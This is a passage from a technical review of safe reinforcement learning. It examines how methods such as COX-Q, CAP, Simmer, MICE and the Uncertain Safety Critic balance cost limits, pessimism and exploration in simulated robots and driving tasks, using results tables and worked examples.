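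COX-Q also limits the size of the shift. Suppose the cost limit is 10, the critics' average cost prediction is 8, and a full shift would add 4. COX-Q then makes half the shift, which brings the predicted cost to 10. If the prediction is already above 10 and the shift would increase it, the agent does not shift. The algorithm also reduces the largest allowed shift when recent costs exceed the cost limit and raises it when they fall.

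These rules do not guarantee safety. The cap uses the critics' average prediction, with no penalty for uncertainty, so if the critics underestimate cost, the cap will allow shifts that are too large. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the control can fail early in training, when the critics have little data.

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on four simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. Each step above the limit cost 1, and the robots were allowed a total cost of 5 per 1,000-step episode. Over ten training runs per robot, COX-Q kept the cost of data collection near or below 5, particularly in the middle and later stages of training. Its final policies incurred almost no cost. When they substituted ORAC's exploration, the training cost was higher. Returns remained high with either method, and even without optimistic exploration, so COX-Q's returns came mainly from its critics.

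The new exploration rule rarely had anything to correct on navigation tasks. The obstacles were sparse, so reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10 per cent of the first 200,000 steps.

The driving tests show the benefits and drawbacks of exploration more clearly. CAL, one of the comparison methods, estimates cost conservatively but does not explore optimistically. Unsafe events in training are collisions and road departures, and the test results are out of 2,000 episodes.

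| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC-style | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| | Collisions in tests | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Timeouts in tests | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| | Collisions in tests | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Timeouts in tests | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
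| | Collisions in tests | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Timeouts in tests | 17 | 86 | 5 |

COX-Q had 7 to 52 per cent more unsafe events than CAL in training, but only a little over half as many collisions in the tests. The two methods also use different critics, so exploration may not explain the whole difference. Comparing COX-Q with the ORAC-style agent is a better test of exploration, because both used the same type of critic. These two agents had almost the same number of collisions when overtaking, so the ORAC-style agent's hesitation did not make it measurably safer.

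### Learning from a mentor

An agent can also learn from a mentor that is not bound by the agent's pessimistic estimates. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent that sometimes lets a mentor choose its next action. The mentor could be a person or an existing policy that the designers trust. The agent has no separate cost signal, so it is pessimistic about reward instead.

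The agent gives each possible model of the world a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 0.95, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across the selected models. A higher β brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their current probabilities. It then calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers and the mentor acts. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, the agent's pessimistic value is 0.4 and the mentor's sampled value is 0.7. If the random amount is spread evenly between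 0 and 2, the agent defers 15 per cent of the time. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run performance is at least as good as the mentor's and that the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

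Their safety theorem covers almost any event that has never happened before and that the agent's models can describe. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers do not have to know what the event is or be able to define it.

The proof uses a false model that matches the real world perfectly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish this model from the true one. If β is high enough, the false model stays in the set that the agent considers, and the agent avoids the event. The theorem thus uses self-perpetuating pessimism as a safeguard. However, the agent treats harmless novelties the same way, so it has to wait for the mentor to try them.

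The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. It fails with probability at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the false model. If w is one in a million, keeping this probability below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor choose actions for a period before the agent takes control could reduce this problem by raising the probability of the true model.

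The agent is also impossible to compute in general, and its performance results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter explain that total regret cannot be bounded in such general environments, because one early mistake might trap the agent permanently.

### Policies that stay out of reach

Some permitted policies may remain unavailable however much an agent explores within its safe set. For example, a car that must get past a row of tyres might start with a policy that passes safely on the left, although the route on the right is also safe and much faster. The two groups of safe policies are disconnected, because a car that gradually shifted its route from left to right would at some point drive into the tyres.

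The theoretical version of ActSafe adds only policies close to those already in its safe set, so it cannot cross this gap. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) states that an agent "cannot hope to discover disconnected safe policies" if reaching them requires running policies that may be unsafe. Vignola and colleagues likewise compare their agent only with policies that can be reached from the initial ones through a continuous path of safe policies.

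The practical version of ActSafe permits any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, whether or not it is connected to earlier ones. If the tyre positions are known and the floor is the same on both sides, data from driving on the left may be enough to certify the route on the right. But if the floor on the right might be icy and driving on the left gives no information about that, the route cannot be certified. In the Gaussian process example, data from three length scales away reduce the uncertainty by less than 0.1 per cent.

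In that case, the lost return is permanent. If the best policy on the left earns 20 per episode and the best on the right earns 30, the car loses 10 per episode however long it trains. The loss from an ordinary uncertainty penalty shrinks as the agent collects data, but here the agent can never collect the data it needs.

Sometimes the gap exists only because of the safety margin. Suppose the limit is 25 and the safest path between two groups of policies includes policies with costs of up to 24.5. With a margin of 1, the agent may use only policies with a cost of up to 24, so it cannot cross. With a margin of 0.25, it can. Vignola and colleagues note that a smaller margin can join separate regions, but their method then needs more data and more sampled models. If every path includes a policy with a cost of 26, reducing the margin will not help.

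The designer can get around such a gap by providing a safe policy on the other side, or data from a mentor, a simulator or supervised trials. The warm-up in ActSafe's image-based tests may have provided such data by accident, because for 200,000 steps the robots could drive anywhere and collect data on both sides of any gap. We therefore can't tell from their later returns how much an agent would lose if it had to stay within its safe set from the start.

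## Annealing the penalty and tuning it from observed cost

Exploration lowers the uncertainty u but leaves the penalty weight κ fixed. A designer can also make the agent less pessimistic during training by lowering κ or changing the cost limit it trains under. Depending on the method, the penalty falls automatically as data accumulate, follows a schedule, or responds to the cost the agent actually incurs.

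### Penalties that fall with data

Ma and colleagues use a penalty of κ/√n on their grid, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. Halving the penalty takes four times as much data. With κ = 1, it is 0.5 after 4 trials, 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000. The penalty falls only where the agent has been, so this decay can't help a robot that the penalty keeps out of a room.

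The penalty can also fall too fast if n overstates what the agent has learned. On a grid, each trial of an action is an independent draw from the same distribution, but a walking robot records many nearly identical steps in a row. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *SHAPO*, whose method is pessimistic about the policy instead of the predicted cost. Before each update, SHAPO finds a nearby policy that should perform worse and computes the update from that policy. A parameter δ limits how far that policy may be from the current one. In theory, δ should be about 1.35/n to guard against the worst 5 per cent of plausible outcomes, where n is the number of independent samples.

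If n counts every step, δ falls to 0.00001, the smallest value Mani and colleagues searched, after about 135,000 steps of a 10-million-step run. The agent would then do nearly all of its training with almost no pessimism. Mani and colleagues prefer to keep δ constant, which has the reverse effect of annealing. Relative to the growing amount of data, a constant δ gives little pessimism early, when pessimism would suppress exploration, and more later.

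Their experiments do not settle the choice. On a Safety Gym navigation task, both versions outperformed PID-Lagrangian, the method they modified. Even a version that guarded against only the worst 40 per cent of outcomes performed well, although its δ would fall to 0.00001 after about 3,200 steps. Some of the benefit may therefore come from another part of SHAPO, which makes the critics less sensitive to small changes in their weights.

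### Shortening the look-ahead

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, schedule pessimism by the number of visits to each state instead of by time. Their agent can see which states within a certain radius are unsafe. For each action, it calculates the probability of entering an unsafe state if it then made the worst possible moves for H steps, and it rules out the action if that probability reaches a fixed threshold.

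In a state it has never visited, the agent looks as far ahead as it can see and may take only the least risky action. As visits accumulate, the number of moves it looks ahead, H, shrinks to 1, and the agent may choose from more of the actions below the risk threshold. With H = 2, it avoids squares from which two bad moves would lead into a hazard, while with H = 1 it avoids only squares next to a hazard.

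Hasanbeig and colleagues tested this on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe squares. At first, the agent assumed every move would succeed, but 15 per cent of moves took it to a random nearby square. Without protection, it ended in an unsafe square in 36.48 per cent of 500 training episodes and needed 500 episodes to learn the task. The protected agent learned the task in 170 episodes and never ended in an unsafe square. In the video game Pacman, protection cut the failure rate over 20,000 episodes from 52.69 to 10.77 per cent. Caution probably sped up learning on the grid because each failure ended the episode before the agent reached its goal.

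These results show that the protection helps, but not that relaxing it does, because Hasanbeig and colleagues did not test an agent with a constant look-ahead. They also chose a threshold of 0.82 to be close to the true success rate of 0.85, which a designer would not normally know. The threshold never relaxes, so they acknowledge that it can change the final policy where the safest and most rewarding behaviours differ.

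### Scheduling the cost limit

A schedule can also change the cost limit C. Training under a limit of 10 when the true limit is 25 permits the same policies as adding 15 to every policy's cost. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, this margin is the same for familiar and unfamiliar routes.

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start with a strict cost limit and relax it during training, a method they call Simmer. They had observed that agents with lower limits had smaller bursts of cost early in training, and suggest that an agent quickly learns to avoid extremely unsafe actions. In Safety Gym, they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 and let the agent observe how much of its cost budget remained in the episode. The table compares Simmer with PID-Lagrangian, which trained under a limit of 25 throughout. Training cost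 is the average per 100 steps, so a limit of 25 per episode corresponds to 2.5.

| Task | Return, fixed limit | Return, rising limit | Training cost, fixed limit | Training cost, rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.2 | 25.2 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| PointButton1 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 2.56 | 1.83 |
| PointPush1 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 2.28 | 1.77 |
| CarGoal1 | 27.5 | 24.0 | 2.55 | 1.78 |
| CarButton1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.55 | 1.81 |
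| CarPush1 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 2.01 | 1.44 |

Simmer reduced training cost by 22 to 30 per cent, and the final costs of the two methods were similar. The schedule alone could account for most of the reduction. An agent that spent equal time under limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25, with its cost always equal to the limit, would average 17.5 per episode, or 1.75 per 100 steps. On five of the six tasks, the measured training cost was between 1.77 and 1.83 per 100 steps.

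The effect on return is less clear. Simmer's return was lower on four tasks and higher on two, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation in the results. Simmer's agents could also see their remaining budget, and on three tasks the two methods used different settings for updating λ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule.

The schedule is slow. Each stage lasted 200 rounds of 53,248 steps, so the agent trained for about 32 million steps before it could use the full limit. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge this inefficiency. They also assume that the agent can solve the task under every limit in the schedule. If the first limit is too strict, the agent may freeze until the limit rises. They offer no safety guarantee and consider an initial burst of violations unavoidable for a method that starts without a model or a safe policy.

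Other methods start with a loose limit and tighten it. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) lowers the limit linearly from a value above the true limit, because an inaccurate safety critic penalises the agent too much early in training, and the agent may then settle in a safe region too soon. The method also caps the critic's forecast of future cost at the limit to reduce overestimates.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* starts from the agent's current cost and uses a smooth curve. If the cost starts at 75 and is not changing, the true limit is 25 and the speed setting is 0.1, the target after t rounds is

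25 + 50(1 + 0.1t)e^(−0.1t).

It falls to about 62 after 10 rounds, 45 after 20 and 27 after 50. This is meant to avoid the abrupt rise in λ that a large initial violation would cause.

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) sets the training limit according to the agent's current performance. It covers tasks where the agent earns reward only at the goal, so an agent under a strict limit may never earn any. Its algorithm keeps the training limit as close as possible to the true one while still letting the agent earn enough reward to learn from.

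Whether to start strict or loose depends mainly on where the agent trains. A loose start reduces the risk of freezing, and in a simulator the violations it allows harm nobody. On a real robot, it allows the violations that the limit exists to prevent.

### How CAP adjusts the weight

Ma and colleagues' method, CAP, adjusts κ from feedback. After each episode, it measures the real cost J_c and sets

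κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − C)),

where α is a learning rate. If the agent exceeded the limit, κ rises, and if it stayed below, κ falls.

Ma and colleagues call this a proportional-integral (PI) controller. In a PI controller, the proportional part reacts to the current error and the integral part reacts to the sum of past errors. The printed rule has only the integral part. As long as κ stays above zero, its value after t episodes is its starting value plus α times the sum of the gaps J_c − C. If cost jumps to 50 above the limit and α is 0.01, κ rises by only 0.5 per episode, whereas a proportional term would add an immediate response.

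The usual update for λ has the same form, so κ should be prone to the same lag, overshoot and oscillation. On Ma and colleagues' grids, κ did oscillate as it fell. OmniSafe (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, stores κ as a Lagrange multiplier in its version of CAP and updates it with its ordinary multiplier code.

The running robot, HalfCheetah, shows how the rule releases an idle agent. Its cost limit is 152, and random movements cost 52.7 per episode. With an illustrative α of 0.01, κ changes by

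0.01 × (52.7 − 152) ≈ −1

per episode. Starting from 10, κ would reach zero in about 10 of the 100 training episodes. A frozen robot with a cost of 5.4 would get there in about 7.

The experiments updated κ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps. If the gap stays roughly constant, Adam moves κ by about its learning rate per episode, however large the gap is. For HalfCheetah, that rate was 0.1 and κ started at 1, so an idle robot would still lose its penalty in about 10 episodes. If κ had started at 10, this would have taken the whole training run, so the starting value matters more than the printed rule suggests.

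Because the rule lowers the penalty quickly, it can remove most of it just before the robot becomes fast enough to break the limit. Early in training, the robot's cost is low because it cannot yet run, so the low cost is weak evidence that its model is accurate.

### When the cost limit is zero

In Car-Racing, where the limit is zero, the rule can raise κ but never lower it, the same problem as with λ. An agent that froze because κ was too high would stay frozen unless its uncertainty fell for some other reason.

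Ma and colleagues' appendix describes no special rule for this case. They started κ at 0.1, a tenth of its starting value for HalfCheetah, and reduced the learning rate to 0.01, so κ could rise to roughly 2 at most over about 200 episodes. Feedback could only raise the penalty, but the low start and slow rise kept it moderate.

The results fit this account. With κ fixed at 0.1, the car earned a return of 35.4 and had 149 violating episodes. With κ fixed at 1, it earned a return of 6.2 and had 30.3 violating episodes. CAP fell between the two, with a return of 21.7 and 93.3 violating episodes, as one would expect if κ rose from 0.1 during training. In a longer run, κ would keep rising whenever the car skidded, although the total penalty κu might still fall as the model improved.

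A designer could avoid this one-way movement by setting a small positive target for the controller or by letting κ decay slowly after episodes without a violation. Either change would allow some skidding.

### CAP against fixed weights

Ma and colleagues first compared CAP with fixed weights on 100 random grids with a cost limit of 0.1. Each agent trained for 30 rounds, and the table gives the average number of rounds in which its policy exceeded the limit.

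| Weight κ | Final return | Final cost | Violating policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by CAP | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

CAP came close to the best permitted return and had no violations on any grid. Every positive fixed penalty weight led to violations and a lower return. An agent with no penalty earned slightly more than CAP in the end, but about a third of its policies during training broke the limit.

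Ma and colleagues explain that a single weight can be too small for one grid and too large for another. The violations do vary widely between grids. With κ = 0.01, their mean was 6.0 and their standard deviation was 8.0.

CAP also benefited from a search for a workable starting weight, repeated for each grid, which may have prevented many early violations before feedback had any effect. The grids were small enough to calculate a policy's expected cost exactly, without the noise that a real agent would face. Comparing CAP with a fixed weight chosen by the same search would show how much the feedback contributes.

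The two larger tasks are harder tests, because the agent estimates its cost from one episode.

| Weight κ | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Violating episodes | Car-Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by CAP | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1,092.9 | 111.5 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
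| 0.1 | 1,774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 0 | 1,588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |

At κ = 10, the agent learned almost nothing on either task. On HalfCheetah, the agent with κ = 0.1 earned more reward than CAP, but its final cost was well above the limit.

On Car-Racing, CAP and the agents with κ = 1 and κ = 10 all finished with a cost of 0.4. CAP had by far the highest return, but it had three times as many violations during training as the agent with κ = 1. The agent with κ = 10 also had more violations than the agent with κ = 1, possibly because it learned too little about driving to avoid skids, though the difference may be noise.

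Ma and colleagues tested no fixed weight between 0.1 and 1, and on HalfCheetah a constant 0.5 might have done as well as CAP. Their results therefore show that CAP can find a reasonable weight without a manual search, but not that changing the weight during training is better than keeping a well-chosen weight fixed.

CAP also needed much less data than methods without a world model. On HalfCheetah, CAP used 100,000 steps, while PPO-Lagrangian needed a million to match CAP's return and had violations in 108 of about 1,000 episodes. The world model probably accounts for much of the difference in data.

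### Objections to tuning from observed cost

Adjusting κ from observed cost gives up the safety guarantee, because CAP lowers κ after every episode whose cost is below the limit, without checking that the penalty still covers the model's error. It raises κ again only after a violation. A designer could set a minimum for κ, but a minimum high enough to preserve the guarantee would again make the penalty so large that no policy is allowed.

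An integral rule also steers the average cost towards the limit C, because κ can settle above zero only if the average gap between the cost and C is zero. This satisfies a limit on expected cost, but some episodes, perhaps half, will exceed C. After 100 episodes on HalfCheetah, CAP's cost was still 5 per cent below the limit, so it had apparently not reached this balance. If each violating episode matters, the designer can set the controller's target below C.

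A single episode can be a poor measure of expected cost. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy has a cost of 5 in 95 per cent of episodes and 500 in the rest. Its expected cost is 29.75, which is over the limit. But there is a 36 per cent chance of 20 low-cost episodes in a row, and with α = 0.01 such a run lowers κ by 4. The next high-cost episode raises κ by 4.75, but only after the harm has occurred.

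Averaging over more episodes reduces this noise but delays the response. Sootla and colleagues faced this trade-off with a version of Simmer that uses feedback to adjust the cost limit. Unlike CAP's printed rule, their controller has both a proportional and an integral part. It also smooths the measured error and stops the integral part from building up while the controller is making its largest permitted change.

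On a simulated pendulum that had to obey the limit in every episode, heavy smoothing kept the controller close to its planned schedule, but violations continued throughout training. With little smoothing, the controller responded to most violations, but the limit changed abruptly early in training. Sootla and colleagues recommend starting with little smoothing. When they removed the safeguard on the integral part, the controller stayed at its largest permitted change and violations increased.

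Raising κ can also penalise the wrong behaviour, because a larger penalty tends to exclude unfamiliar routes first. If the violations come from a familiar route whose cost the model underestimates, the controller may forbid a harmless but unfamiliar route long before it forbids the familiar one. In practice, new data from the familiar route would probably correct the model before κ rose enough to exclude that route, but κ would still have risen in the meantime.

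CAP uses one weight, κ, everywhere, so low cost in familiar areas also reduces the penalty in unfamiliar ones, even though it is little evidence that they are safe. Suppose the limit is 25, κ is 10, and the robot repeats a familiar route that costs 5. With α = 0.01, κ falls by 0.2 per episode. After 38 episodes, κ is below 2.5, so a room with a predicted cost of 0 and an uncertainty of 10 now has a penalized cost below the limit. The robot may enter it despite having learned nothing new about it. This ends a case of self-perpetuating pessimism if the room is harmless, but leads to collisions if the room is full of hazards that the model missed.

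## Concentrating pessimism where cost is uncertain and high

CAP adjusts a single penalty weight for all states, while another approach makes the agent more pessimistic in some states than in others. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, observe that overestimating cost discourages exploration, while underestimating cost encourages it. An overestimate is therefore useful near a hazard, where exploration is dangerous, but on open floor it discourages exploration that would be safe.

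### Why critics underestimate cost

Without deliberate pessimism, safety critics tend to underestimate cost. When an agent exceeds its limit, training favours the actions with the lowest predicted cost, and the lowest of several noisy predictions is probably too low. For example, if ten actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest prediction will average about 6.9. The critic also learns from its own predictions, so the error spreads to earlier states.

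Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* why such errors do more harm in cost estimates than in reward estimates. A reward critic is useful as long as it ranks actions correctly, but the size of a cost estimate also matters because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 26 and the estimate is 24, the multiplier λ falls when it should rise.

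Wu and colleagues compared a SAC-Lagrangian critic's predictions with the average cost of 100 real episodes and found that the critic severely underestimated the cost. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 episodes and found the same bias in PID-Lagrangian and in constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which enforces the cost limit at each policy update without a learned multiplier.

The simplest remedy is to raise every estimate. CAL, the method from Wu and colleagues used for comparison in the driving tests, estimates cost as an ensemble's average prediction plus k times its standard deviation. This reduces violations but also excludes good policies. To exclude fewer of them, CAL adjusts λ by the same kind of rule as ORAC, but with the pessimistic cost estimate instead of an optimistic one. This keeps the policy close to the boundary, where the data it collects reduce the ensemble's disagreement,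 so the policy can move closer to the true limit. In two test tasks, cost and return were much steadier with this adjustment than with the ensemble alone.

Tightening the cost limit itself can be much more damaging. *AutoCost* (2023) tested CPO with limits below zero, which no policy can meet. It reports that a limit of −1 eliminated violations but greatly reduced return, because each CPO update then optimized only for cost.

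### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues propose MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), which raises predicted cost near places where the agent has already incurred a cost. The agent stores the unsafe states that its previous policy visited, in a compressed form that roughly preserves the distances between them. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and gives each a similarity of

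0.001 / (distance² + 0.001).

The intrinsic cost is the square root of the sum of these similarities, and it is an extra cost that does not come from the environment. The table shows its value, before MICE rescales it, when all ten stored states are equally far away.

| Distance | Similarity of each state | Intrinsic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 0.03 | 0.53 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
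| 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

MICE adds β times the intrinsic cost to the observed cost when it trains the critic. It raises β if the critic's estimates are below the costs of recent episodes and lowers β if they are above. It also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update, so the extra cost fades as training continues, even if the critic still underestimates cost. With γ = 0.99, γⁿ falls below 0.01 after about 460 updates.

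Gao and colleagues prove that the expected cost after each policy update is at most

C − I + √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)².

I is the total discounted intrinsic cost of the new policy, including the factor β, and φ limits the size of the update. The quantity ε measures how much the new policy's actions can change expected future cost in any one state. CPO's bound is the same except that it omits I. A policy that passes close to remembered hazards has a large I, so it must keep its real cost further below the limit than a policy that avoids them, which can use almost the full limit.

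The bound is very loose. With the experiments' values of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed a limit of 25 by up to 140 − I.

A second theorem states that the critic's estimates converge to the true costs if the environment is finite and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that avoids remembered hazards does not meet the second condition, so the theorem does not rule out self-perpetuating pessimism.

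Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six training runs of 10 million steps per method, and reported the results as learning curves. On the navigation tasks, MICE reduced violations and matched or exceeded the return of the comparison methods. On the running tasks, it had no violations during training, was as safe as Simmer, the method with a rising cost limit, and earned more reward. The critic's average error approached zero. Taking the higher of two critics' predictions, a common remedy for underestimation, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

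The most direct evidence for targeting pessimism comes from a test that replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Return fell, and the agent had more violations with a constant of 5 than with 3. A constant makes all states look more costly, so it doesn't help the agent tell which ones to avoid.

### How the Uncertain Safety Critic works

MICE targets states that resemble known dangers, whether or not the critic is uncertain about them. Bethell and colleagues' Uncertain Safety Critic accounts for both uncertainty and predicted cost.

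It first gives each recorded sample an uncertainty score based on influence, meaning how sensitive the critic's weights are to that sample. Let g list how much the predicted cost would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. The score is

u = gᵀ(Σgᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹g,

where the sum covers the current training batch, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small constant that makes the inverse possible. The score is high when the prediction depends on weights that the rest of the batch does little to determine. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for each state and action, u would be about 1/n, where n is the number of times that entry occurs in the batch.

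The score then becomes a weight, w = log(1 + u), which doubles if the sample's predicted cost is above the batch average. In the table example, the weights would be:

| Occurrences in the batch | Below-average predicted cost | Above-average predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Finally, w scales the pessimistic part of the critic's loss:

½(Q_C(s, a) − target)² + ½w(z(s, a) − log Σ exp z(s, a′)).

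Here z is the predicted cost, standardized by the batch's mean and standard deviation, and the actions a′ are alternatives sampled uniformly from all possible actions. The first term fits the observed costs. The second raises the predicted cost of the alternatives and lowers that of the recorded action. The paper prints the two parts of the second term in the opposite order, which would make the alternatives look safer. The order here follows the paper's written description, in which the loss is higher when the alternatives look safer than the recorded action.

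The logarithm concentrates the increase on alternatives that already have high estimated costs. If two alternatives have standardised costs of 0 and 2, the second receives 88 per cent of the increase. The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead applies the same strength of pessimism, α, to every sample, and takes its alternatives from the current policy. SHAPO also varies pessimism, but does so through the policy update. Mani and colleagues show that SHAPO gives more influence to rare unsafe actions and less to actions that are already safe.

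The weighting can fail to concentrate pessimism where cost is uncertain, because the score depends on a batch of only 64 samples, while the agent stores up to 200,000. A familiar situation that occurs once in the batch could therefore look as uncertain as one the agent has met only once. Similar samples share information in a neural network, which may reduce this problem. But the network has more than 65,000 weights, so 64 samples leave most of them undetermined, and many scores could be close to the maximum.

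The doubling also depends on predicted cost, so if the critic underestimates a hazard, the sample may fall below the batch average and not get the extra weight, even though the agent needs it there.

In addition, the weight w comes from the recorded action but determines how much pessimism the critic applies to the alternatives. Suppose a robot has turned left at a junction thousands of times and never turned right. The critic's uncertainty about the left turn is low, so w is small, and the right turn receives little extra cost even though the robot has no data on it. This could help the robot explore, but the pessimism is not proportional to the uncertainty about the action being considered.

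### Estimating uncertain costs from neighbours

The weighted loss makes the critic cautious where data is scarce but does not reduce its uncertainty there. Bethell and colleagues warn that this pessimism can perpetuate itself, leaving poorly covered regions "permanently over-penalised". To address this, they add a refinement step after each critic update.

The algorithm selects the most uncertain samples in the batch and finds nearby samples whose costs the critic predicts confidently. It then sets each uncertain sample's target cost to the average of its neighbours' costs, weighted by one over their distance. For example, if two neighbours at distances 1 and 3 have costs of 0 and 4, their weights are 75 and 25 per cent, so the target is 1. A second penalty limits how far one refinement step can move the critic's predictions.

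Bethell and colleagues tested the refinement by training a version without it. The table shows average reward and cost per episode during training, over five runs.

| Task | Cost limit | Reward without | Reward with | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 6.56 | 6.55 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 8.74 | 8.84 | 5.53 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 6.31 | 6.38 | 6.37 | 6.02 |
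| CarButton2 | 5 | 7.49 | 7.69 | 8.02 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 0.55 | 3.92 | 3.34 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 6.64 | 3.76 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

Reward was similar with and without refinement on the four car tasks, but cost was higher without it on all six tasks. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. But if refinement had no effect, the chance of cost being lower with it on all six tasks would be only about 1 in 64. Average cost was also lower with refinement on all six tasks in later deployment tests. A shorter version of the paper by Bethell and colleagues gives slightly different figures for CarGoal2 without refinement (a reward of 8.84 and a cost of 5.44), but the pattern is the same.

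These results do not fit the stated reason for refinement very well. If the unrefined critic over-penalised uncertain regions, its agents should have been too cautious, with lower reward and cost than the refined agents. Instead they incurred more cost. On HalfCheetah, they also earned more reward, so refinement made that agent more cautious. Refinement raised reward substantially only on FetchReach, where a robot arm moves to a target, and the rewards there varied widely between runs.

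Bethell and colleagues suggest that refinement sharpens blurred cost estimates, which would help an agent both avoid hazards and use safe routes. Their ablation is consistent with this but does not test it, because they measured the accuracy of the critic's cost maps only with refinement. The agent completed the task in every deployment run both with and without refinement, so refinement was apparently not needed to prevent freezing.

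Refinement adds no observations and relies on the assumption that nearby actions have similar costs. This is reasonable on open floor but false at the edge of a hazard. For example, if a narrow post stands between two safe paths, the average cost of the two paths is zero, but driving between them would cause a collision.

Refinement can also lower the estimated cost of a collision that the agent has already recorded. If the robot has hit the post only once, that sample may receive a high uncertainty score, and refinement will pull its cost towards those of its safe neighbours. The main loss still pulls the estimate towards the observed cost, but only when the sample appears in a batch. Limiting each step prevents sudden changes, but the estimate can still drift in the wrong direction over many steps.

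### Whether the scores track real errors

Targeting pessimism by uncertainty works only if the critic's errors are larger where its uncertainty score is higher. To check this, Bethell and colleagues plotted prediction error against the uncertainty score and found that error rose almost steadily with it. They also discarded the most uncertain predictions and found that the average error of the rest fell as they discarded more.

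Both curves show that the scores rank predictions usefully, but not that the scores are the right size for a penalty that must cover the critic's error. If predictions with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 had errors of 5 and 6, the ranking would be perfect, but a penalty proportional to the score would double while the error rose by only 20%. The curves also do not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, although only underestimates make a hazard look safe.

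A good ranking on familiar data may not hold in new conditions. In Khan and Šiljak's block-pushing test, an ensemble became less accurate on a slippery floor even though its members disagreed less. Li and colleagues say the main limitation of their method, COX-Q, is the reliability of uncertainty estimates. Its critics are trained on their pooled predictions, which may make them agree about unfamiliar situations even when they are wrong.

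MICE sets β from the measured gap between predicted and actual cost, without an uncertainty score. Gao and colleagues show that this gap approaches zero on average, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel in an average. A critic that predicts 5 too much on open floor and 5 too little beside a hazard could have an average error of zero, and MICE would leave β unchanged.

### Hazards the agent has not met

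MICE adds almost no cost near a hazard until the agent has incurred a cost somewhere similar, so it does not protect against the first accident of each kind. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is expensive. They also argue that the memory helps the agent avoid returning to dangers it has forgotten. But the memory holds unsafe states from the previous policy, so a long run of safe policies could leave it nearly empty.

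In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (2026), Yang, Teh and colleagues describe a broader form of this problem, which they call the safety paradox. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations for the critic to learn from. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this raises the upper bound on the critic's error. The error itself may not grow, but a long safe record is weaker evidence of the critic's accuracy than it appears.

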